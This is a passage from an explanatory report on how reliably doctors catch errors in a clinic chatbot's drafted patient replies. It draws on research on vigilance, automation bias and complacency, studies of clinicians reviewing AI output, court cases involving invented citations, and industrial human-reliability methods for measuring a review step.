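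*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large change. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

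They also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people may learn to expect nothing. The clinic's doctors seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. In simulated tests of spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. In some sorting tasks it reversed, and people counted more things as belonging to the rare category. A doctor who reacted like that would query doses that were merely unusual, which would take time but catch more errors.

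The mammogram study suggests the opposite, because specialists in a screening clinic rarely learn right away which cancers they missed. The clinic should therefore expect some prevalence effect, but can't assume it will be the same size as in the laboratory. The effect may also be weak for obvious errors. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, and suggests the task may have been too easy.

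The 0.3% also includes some much rarer kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

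If the clinic's serious errors were split evenly among six kinds, such as tenfold doses and missed drug interactions, each kind would appear in 0.05% of drafts. A doctor would see any particular kind about once every 50 working days. The comparison with the game holds only if doctors look for each kind separately. A doctor who checks for anything that could hurt the patient may treat all six kinds as one target, which would be six times as common.

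### Trusting a system that is usually right

Complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. It grows as people use the system, so in the clinic it would probably take weeks or months to develop. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published the classic experiments in 1993. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. People monitored the engines well when they had no other task.

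Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the later research and also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

At the clinic, a doctor might check every draft against the patient's record in the first week but only one in ten after six months, and fewer still on days when the waiting room is full. This is understandable, because 97% of drafts contain no error that matters and most checks find nothing. But a doctor who misses half of the errors notices 0.6 a day instead of 1.2, and will think the chatbot errs in 1.5% of drafts rather than the true 3%. Each missed error makes the chatbot look more reliable, which gives the doctor another reason to check less.

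Automation bias is giving an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants. It can affect a single decision on the first day. It leads to two kinds of error:

- In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice from the system despite evidence against it. The draft says 5 mg and the record says 0.5 mg, but the doctor supposes that the hospital must have raised the dose.
- In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The draft says nothing about signs of bleeding, and the doctor doesn't think of adding them.

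The second kind is the reviewer's error, and is different from an omission in the draft, although one often leads to the other.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes. They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The aid was usually helpful, but it made volunteers worse at noticing what the instruments showed, and they responded far less often than those who relied only on the instruments. The experiment tested students rather than airline pilots, but Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts too. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Medical research has similarly found that people reading mammograms were much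 less accurate when an AI's suggestions were wrong.

A complacent doctor doesn't open the record, while a biased one may open it and explain away how it differs from the draft. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Someone who glances at the record expecting it to match the draft may miss the decimal point. Still, knowing whether the record was open can help the clinic choose a fix. If doctors approve wrong doses without opening it, the software could show the recorded dose beside the one in the draft. That may not be enough if they already had the record in front of them.

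### What is different about text

Most of this research concerns pictures, dials and alarms. Text adds difficulties of its own, although the evidence for them is less direct.

A letter from a tired colleague often shows signs of fatigue. It may contain a half-finished sentence or the wrong patient's name, which makes the reader slow down. When a chatbot gets a dose wrong, the sentence is usually as polished as the rest, so doctors who have spent years treating clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking lose that warning. This is an inference from how models write. The clinic could test it by putting the same errors into polished and clumsy versions of a draft and comparing which errors doctors catch in each.

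A draft also proposes an answer before the doctor has thought of one. Suppose a patient complains of being tired all the time, and the chatbot drafts sound advice about sleep. A reviewing doctor will probably consider whether that advice is right, but might have asked about heavy periods or a new medicine if starting with a blank page. This is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, contrasts clinicians whose judgement is anchored by a system's output with those who form their own hypotheses first and treat the output as one piece of evidence. The contrast is a proposed framework, not a finding. It resembles the argument that people who read an AI's list of hazards stop looking for others.

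Omissions are even harder to notice. Eye-tracking research divides radiologists' misses into three types: the radiologist never looks at the target, looks at it for less than about half a second, or studies it and wrongly dismisses it. Wolfe reports that these were traditionally thought to be about equally common. A missing warning fits none of the three, because it isn't anywhere on the page for a reviewer to look at.

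People looking for one thing can miss another, even when it is visible. Wolfe and other researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for small white lumps in the lungs. Only four reported the gorilla. Similarly, a doctor checking the doses in a chatbot's output could miss a promise of an appointment that nobody has booked.

Finding one error can also make a second harder to find. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", although Wolfe explains that people don't always stop looking after the first discovery. Sometimes the first target uses up their attention, or draws it towards things that look similar. A doctor who corrects a misspelt surname and two awkward phrases in a letter may feel they have reviewed it thoroughly, and approve it with the wrong dose still in it. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how carefully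 someone has checked.

### Bainbridge's irony

Engineers usually automate a task because a machine can do it more reliably than a person. They then ask the person to watch the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, argued that this can leave people with a harder job than they had before. Several of her points apply closely to a doctor reviewing a queue of AI drafts.

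Bainbridge argued that a long run of good performance undermines monitoring, and later research on complacency agrees. Citing Mackworth, she also wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is too strong as a general rule, since people in the experiments still caught half or more of the signals after an hour or two. The usual way to force people to look was to make them keep a log, but she doubted this would work because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone reviewing AI output can likewise tick a box marked "I have checked the dose" without noticing what the dose is.

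People also lose skills they don't use. Operators who had once run a plant by hand could judge whether the machine was working properly. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on those skills, and that later operators would never acquire them. The clinic's current doctors learned what a good reply contains by writing thousands of them. A doctor who joins in ten years may have written very few, and so find it harder to notice what a draft leaves out.

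People who do a task themselves also develop an understanding of the situation as they work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A doctor has to read the record and decide what is wrong before writing a reply, but a reviewer can approve a finished reply without that understanding.

She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a system that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late. A chatbot that lacks a patient's allergy list would fail obviously if it stopped and reported that the list was missing. If it writes a confident letter anyway, nothing alerts the reviewer to the missing list.

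As models improve, errors become rarer and so probably easier to miss. For example, if a new model made a tenth as many serious errors, the doctors' miss rate might double, from an assumed 30% to an assumed 60%.

| | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in drafts each year | 156 | 15.6 |
| Working days between serious errors, for one doctor | 8 | 83 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 60% |
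| Serious errors that doctors catch each year | 109 | 6 |
| Serious errors that reach patients each year | 47 | 9 |

Patients are much safer with the better model. The number of serious errors that reach them falls to about a fifth, although it would have fallen to a tenth if the doctors had stayed as alert as before. The doctors missed 30% of the old model's serious errors, so patients are better off with any model that makes fewer than 30% as many, even if the doctors catch none of them.

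The irony is therefore a reason to rely less on review when the model changes, not an argument against better models. In this example, the doctors read 52,000 drafts a year to catch six serious errors. If the clinic then let the chatbot answer more dangerous questions because "a doctor checks everything", it would be relying on a check that was half as reliable as before, measured by the errors that get through.

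Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also saw that training may not help people tell which of a computer's decisions to reject when an organisation uses the computer because its judgement is better than theirs. A doctor at the clinic can check a dose against the record, but may face this problem when the draft covers five interacting drugs and the doctor only has a feeling that the answer is wrong.

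### When attention is not the problem

All these explanations assume that the doctor could have caught the error. That isn't always true, so not every miss is a lapse of attention.

A simplerKind of explanation is lack of time. If the clinic allows half an hour for 40 drafts, the doctor has 45 seconds for each. Reading a 150-word letter at 250 words a minute takes 36 seconds, which leaves nine seconds to open the record, find the dose and compare it with the letter. Even an alert and suspicious doctor would have to approve many drafts without checking them.

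Reviewers also miss errors because they lack knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that the antibiotic clarithromycin can be dangerous when taken with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, will approve a draft that allows both, however carefully they read it. Sánchez concludes from earlier research that gaps in knowledge contribute to wrong diagnoses about as much as biased thinking does, and that attempts to correct only the biases have had inconsistent results. Diagnosis differs from checking a letter, but both require recognising a wrong answer.

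How well the laboratory results apply to doctors is also uncertain. *The vigilance decrement* acknowledges that many experiments in its field seem artificial. Watching a pointer is monotonous and needs no expertise, whereas each patient's message is different and the doctor cares about the outcome. That could keep doctors engaged for longer than Mackworth's volunteers were. But doctors have to recognise errors that nobody has described in advance, while the volunteers knew exactly what a signal looked like.

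The clinic doesn't have to settle these questions in general, because each cause should leave a different pattern in its own records.

| Cause | Pattern to look for | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Misses increase late in a long session | Shorter sessions with breaks |
| Prevalence effect | Fresh doctors miss rare errors that they catch when errors are common | Giving doctors a pile in which errors are less rare |
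| Complacency | Doctors open the record less often as months pass, especially when busy | Protected time for review, and regular news of what it missed |
| Automation bias and anchoring | Doctors see the contrary evidence but keep the draft's answer | Deciding on the main advice before seeing the draft |
| Omissions in the draft | Doctors catch false statements but not missing warnings | Listing what a safe reply must contain before reading it |
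| Lack of time | Misses of every kind increase when the queue is long | Fewer drafts or more minutes for each |
| Lack of knowledge | A doctor misses the same kind of error even with plenty of time | Sending those drafts to someone who knows the subject |

Several causes may act at the same time, so the patterns will rarely be this clear. For example, a doctor clearing the queue at the end of a busy day is short of time, tired and used to finding no errors.

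A sensible-sounding remedy can fail if it addresses the wrong cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Neither making people respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased the detection of rare ones. They also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. In some experiments, people missed targets because they had got so used to pressing the key for "nothing there" that they pressed it too soon. This suggests giving the doctor a minute to take back an approval before the reply goes out.

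## What experiments and real cases show about reviewers

Research on dials and luggage suggests that people will miss errors in AI output, but the clinic can't estimate a miss rate from that research. To measure one, researchers have to show people AI output with known errors and count how many they correct. Several teams have done this, mostly with doctors. Court records also contain many cases in which a lawyer filed AI output without catching its errors.

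### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the clinic's arrangement. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites each worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

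Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. In a third, the AI overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth draft gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed this last error, and each of the four was missed by at least 65% of them.

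Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% of the doctors must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A clinic that assumed every edited draft had been properly checked would have overlooked these failures.

If the clinic's doctors missed two thirds of the 156 serious errors a year, 104 would reach patients. Two thirds is the miss rate at which the chatbot stops being safer than doctors writing the letters themselves, according to the earlier comparison.

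The clinic shouldn't rely on that exact figure, because it comes from only four errors. Recruiting 200 doctors instead of 20 wouldn't have helped much, since they would all have read the same four. The errors also tested different things, and a doctor who didn't know the current vaccination advice couldn't have corrected the draft by reading it more carefully. The experiment measures how many errors review removes, but it can't show whether drafts make care worse, because it had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without a draft too.

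After the task, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one reply containing an error. The clinic therefore can't find out how well its review works by asking the reviewers.

### Specialists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

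| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, still misread more than half of those images.

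The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right unaided, correct suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, so a third of the gap would come from the benefit of correct suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, and radiologists who used such a poor system every day would probably learn to distrust it.

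A randomised trial in Pakistan found a smaller effect with a language model. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Half received sound advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

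If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points. The researchers assigned doctors to the groups at random, so the wrong advice is the likely cause. AI-Rx describes the result as a 14-point reduction from exposure to AI, but both groups had AI. The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, and doctors with no AI might have done worse than either group. The raw gap is 11.6 points, so the 14-point figure may include a statistical adjustment.

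In a review of this research, Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and can't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The size of the harm is indeed uncertain, but it is harder to doubt that wrong advice does harm, because doctors in both experiments did worse when they received it, despite their expertise and their freedom to reject it.

### Cognitive surrender

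In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

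Participants could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to sometimes give the right answer and sometimes the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time, and answered correctly only 19.7% of the time.

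The chatbot didn't cause all of those mistakes, because many people get the puzzles wrong anyway. In the first experiment, people with no chatbot got 45.8% right. People who had one got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall. If they affected only the people who consulted the chatbot, they lowered those people's accuracy by about 27 points, which is serious but much less than you might assume from the 79.8% figure.

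The word "surrender" also overstates the findings. The researchers recorded only whether people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who thought hard and still accepted it counts the same as someone who copied it without thinking. The participants' confidence is more informative. Those with access to the chatbot averaged 77% confidence in their answers, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

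The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time, but were much worse at correcting them. In the combined analysis, people under time pressure corrected the wrong answer in 6.2% of cases and rejected it but still failed in 13.8%. Running out of time counted as a failure, which may explain some of these failures. A doctor with 45 seconds for each draft could similarly suspect that a dose is wrong but not have time to work out the right one.

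In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. Because the same participants got both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped. The clinic's doctors already have a strong reason to get a letter right, but they don't get immediate feedback.

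Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment on life-and-death decisions in a simulated drone war, which may be a better guide to behaviour when lives are at stake than puzzles for small sums of money. Volunteers saw pictures of the devastation a strike could cause, then classified images as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire. Their first judgements were mostly accurate. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed. The researchers thought the volunteers took the task seriously, although everyone knew the strikes were not real.

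### Whether fading attention is the cause

Biro and colleagues suggested that the large share of sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", but they didn't measure this. Testing for it would have required comparing errors that doctors met early in the session with similar errors that they met late, because an average over the whole session can't show whether attention declined. The doctors may also have lacked knowledge, trusted the drafts from the start or failed to notice what was missing.

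Two of the mammogram studies come closer to measuring attention. RSNA reports that the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment spent less time on each image as the session went on. They may have become less careful, or quicker with unfamiliar software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the typical radiologist's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and radiologists looked less at the cancers. This is direct evidence that an AI's failure to flag a cancer can draw attention away from it, which supports automation bias rather than a gradual loss of vigilance.

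AI-Rx calls the result in Pakistan a neurobiological problem. But the reported results are the doctors' diagnoses, which don't show whether the doctors' brains were tired or the doctors reasonably decided to trust a source that is usually right.

The experiments also differ from the clinic in how common the errors were and how long people reviewed.

| Task | Share of items with wrong AI output | Items per person |
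|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 22% | 18 |
| Mammograms | 24% | 50 |
| Diagnoses in Pakistan | 50% in the group with errors | 6 |
| Puzzles | About 50% | 7 |
| The clinic's drafts | 3%, or 0.3% for serious errors | 200 a week |

Researchers use high error rates so that reviewers see enough errors without having to read too many drafts. If Biro and colleagues had planted serious errors at the clinic's rate, each doctor would have had to read more than 1,300 drafts to see four. But because of the prevalence effect, the clinic's doctors could do worse than the volunteers. They could also do better, because they know their patients and because the planted errors may have been unusually hard to spot.

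None of these experiments followed the same reviewers for weeks, which Shaw and Nave list as one limit of their work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor at work keeps gathering information.

A colonoscopy study in Sánchez's review compared doctors before and after they began using AI routinely. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop suggests that they lost some skill, although something else may have changed between the two periods. The study doesn't show how well they would have caught the AI's mistakes.

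The experiments show that even expert reviewers miss many errors. The idea that reviewers get worse over months is still an inference from older research on complacency. The clinic should take that possibility seriously, since a miss rate measured in the first month may not hold in the sixth. But it shouldn't assume that more alert doctors would catch most of the errors, because the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed two thirds of them in just 18 drafts.

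### The dictation study

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), gives a more encouraging figure. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. The passage is about clinicians editing and approving drafts, so a manager could easily conclude that doctors catch nearly nine in ten errors.

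The numbers come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it.

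| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the errors from 468 to 41, or by 91%, and the doctors then reduced them from 41 to 21, or by 49%. The 49% is the number to compare with the clinic's own review, because no transcriptionist corrects the text before its doctors see it.

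Both percentages need careful interpretation. The transcriptionists had probably removed the easiest errors, leaving the doctors with harder ones. The transcriptionists also had the recording, and their job was to make the text match it. A doctor typically signed about a day after the transcriptionist returned the text, and may have had little more than memory to check the wording against.

Some doctors signed notes without reading them closely. Transcriptionists mark inaudible words with a row of question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Anyone can spot these marks without medical knowledge or the recording, but sixteen signed notes still contained them. In three cases, the missing word was clinically significant.

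Errors from a language model may be harder to catch than these. The software in Zhou and colleagues' study turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", which makes no sense where it appears. It also made an average of 38 errors of all kinds per note, so the transcriptionists had good reason to expect more. When a chatbot gets a dose wrong, the sentence still makes sense, and the reviewer has usually read dozens of correct drafts before it.

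The study is good evidence that review can work when a trained person has the source and enough time to compare the text with it. The clinic can provide the patient's record as the source for a dose, but it has no recording that would reveal a question the chatbot should have asked. Time is also a problem, because O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, 1,000 replies a week would take 75 hours, or 15 hours for each of the five doctors. A reply is usually shorter than a consultation note, but it would have to be very short to need only 45 seconds.

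### Doctors using AI in live work

Records from live use show that clinicians often ignore or heavily rewrite what an AI produces. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in the Netherlands sent 919 messages over 16 weeks with AI drafts available. They started from the draft 58% of the time and from a blank page the rest. When they used the draft, they kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of cases, which amounts to 227 of the 919 replies, or about a quarter.

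*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots elsewhere also seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. It covers research from 2023 to 2025, when models wrote worse letters than they do now. Better drafts will probably need less rewriting, and doctors who rewrite less have fewer chances to notice an error. The Dutch clinicians sent only about nine messages each in 16 weeks, while the clinic's doctors review 40 drafts a day. Neither source counts the errors that reached patients.

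*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, which looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's conclusions. Researchers compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. Software could barely do better than chance at telling the two apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in areas such as diagnosis, tests and treatment. They took this as strong evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes would look much the same if the chatbot had mostly agreed with the doctors, and the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong suggestion.

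Doctors can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%, so the doctors with access would have done better by copying GPT-4's answers. At the clinic, a doctor's review can likewise add errors, for instance by changing a correct but unusual dose, and a count of caught errors would not include these.

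Radiologists who are vulnerable to an AI's mistakes can still find more cancers with its help, if the AI is right often enough. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard two radiologists reading each scan. It also cut the reading work by 44%. The clinic needs to know both the miss rate and the number of errors in the drafts to judge the whole arrangement.

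### Invented citations in court

Lawyers keep filing citations invented by chatbots, even though they can check these unusually easily by looking up the case. Scientific American reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, listed more than 1,400 cases by mid-2026 in which courts had dealt with AI errors. The number of new decisions per quarter had seemed to grow exponentially until autumn 2025, then levelled off at around 350 to 400. At that pace, the total would have passed 2,000 by the end of November 2026.

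In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs contained many invented cases. After learning that one of his filings cited a made-up precedent, he had promised not to do it again. According to one justice, he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". At least one other lawyer was sanctioned that week for continuing after a warning.

These cases can't provide a miss rate. The database includes people who represented themselves, and it counts only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases went undetected. The steady number of decisions could mean that lawyers are using AI more but also checking its output more, or that courts have stopped writing about every instance.

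The cases show that some lawyers don't check even when checking is easy and the penalty is serious. Many of these filings probably had no real check, because a lawyer who looked up each citation would have found that the case didn't exist. This failure differs from the one in Biro and colleagues' experiment, where many doctors edited a draft and still missed the error. Doctors at the clinic could also skip the check, by approving a whole queue of drafts without opening them.

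In a Boston University study described by Scientific American, researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but the warning made no significant difference to how often they checked its mathematics. Some said they already trusted it with numbers, and some blamed the time limit. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" might therefore do little to make doctors check doses if they assume computers get doses right.

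### What health professionals say they check

Researchers can use surveys to ask how often people check a chatbot's work, which court records can't show. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists in the final sample, 56 used a chatbot for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. On average, these 56 said they checked 70.3% of the chatbot's outputs line by line before putting them in the record.

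Suppose the clinic's doctors also checked 70% of drafts and caught every error in them, but gave the rest no useful check. If errors were equally common in both groups, the doctors would miss 30% of serious errors, or about 47 a year. The number would be higher if they missed any errors in the drafts they checked, and lower if they knew which drafts were risky and checked those first.

Of the 56 regular users, 36 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. The survey asked whether they had ever found such an error, and they couldn't report the ones they had missed, so this isn't an error rate. People who trusted chatbots more tended to check less of the output, although the link was modest. Trust may lead people to check less, or people who check less may find fewer errors and so trust chatbots more.

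The sample is small and comes from one hospital, where fewer than half of those invited returned the questionnaire. People may also overstate how carefully they check, especially when the honest answer would suggest that they put unread text in a patient's record. The clinic could get a better figure by having its software record whether the doctor opened the patient's record and how long each draft stayed on the screen. These records would still show only whether the doctor had a chance to catch an error.

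## Measuring a review step and making it more reliable

In a risk analysis, human review is a control with a miss rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of errors in the drafts gives the number that reach patients. At a miss rate of two thirds, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the clinic's 30 weekly errors reach patients, including 2 of the 3 serious ones.

If the hazard log records only that "a doctor reviews every draft", each reader has to guess the miss rate. A manager who guesses one in ten will expect about 16 dangerous replies to reach patients each year, but if the rate is two thirds, 104 will. The clinic therefore needs to measure its own miss rate and find out what would lower it.

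### How other industries rate a human check

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will fail at a task. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, teaches a worksheet method called SPAR-H. The method starts with a 1 in 100 chance that a person misjudges a situation, then multiplies that figure for each condition that makes the task harder. The clinic might rate its review like this.

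| Condition of the review | Rating on the worksheet | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor has 45 seconds for a check that normally takes a little over a minute | Barely adequate time | 10 |
| The clinic's instructions say only "review the draft" | Procedures available, but poor | 5 |
| The doctor has to compare the letter with a record that lists several drugs | Moderately complex | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1, which would mean that the doctor always fails. When three or more conditions make a task harder, the worksheet applies a correction that keeps the result below 1:

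(0.01 × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) ≈ 0.50.

If the doctor had the normal amount of time, the correction wouldn't apply, and the miss rate would be 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 10%. The clinic can use this exercise to see how much may depend on time, but not to get a trustworthy miss rate, because SPAR-H is a method for nuclear plants and a small change of wording can have a large effect. In the original case, where the doctor is short of time, calling the clinic's instructions "incomplete" instead of "poor" would raise their multiplier to 20 and the miss rate to 80%.

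Process safety engineers, who work on fuel depots and chemical plants, count a human check as reducing risk only if it meets certain conditions. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group issued *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Under these standards, analysts should write down what the checker checks and how the checker will succeed where the first person failed. If they are in doubt, they should claim no reduction in risk.

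The guidance also grades how much a checker depends on the person who did the work. Dependency is complete when there is no good reason why the checker would notice the failure, as when a doctor reads only the draft and the dose is wrong but plausible. Dependency is low when the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to reveal likely errors, as when the doctor compares every dose with the live record.

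An operator who responds to an alarm gets limited credit too. They have to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out in time. For an ordinary alarm, the guidance allows analysts to assume a failure rate no lower than one in ten. The guidance also calls for operators to practise the response and for someone to be present at all times. The doctor's task looks harder because no alarm sounds when a draft is wrong.

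Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for roughly estimating accident risk by giving each independent safeguard credit for the accidents it should stop. According to *LOPA and Human Reliability*, a safeguard must meet four conditions to get this credit.

| Condition | What it would mean for the doctor's review |
|---|---|
| Independent | The doctor uses the live record, not the copy that the chatbot worked from |
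| Capable | The doctor has enough time and knows the drugs in question |
| Kept in practice | The doctor still writes some replies without a draft |
| Validated | The clinic has measured the miss rate |

Some companies give human safeguards no credit, partly because they find human error rates hard to measure. In a presentation on the method, HSE (2016) called it "problematic" to demonstrate that operators and their tasks are independent, and asked what happens if the operator has other demands on their time, as the clinic's duty doctor always does.

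Industries that depend on human checks have surprisingly little evidence that they work. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, describe their firm's review for a British nuclear operator, where many of the recorded human failures involved checks. Two-person checks had become a superficial routine, and staff disagreed about what the names of the checks meant. Watson and Sides suggest asking whether five randomly selected workers would understand a check the same way. The clinic can ask its five doctors what they do when they "review" a draft. If three read it for sense and two compare it with the record, the clinic has two different controls with the same name.

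### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

A seeded error is an error that someone adds to the work to measure whether reviewers catch it. Many airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software reveals whether it was an added picture. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the picture.

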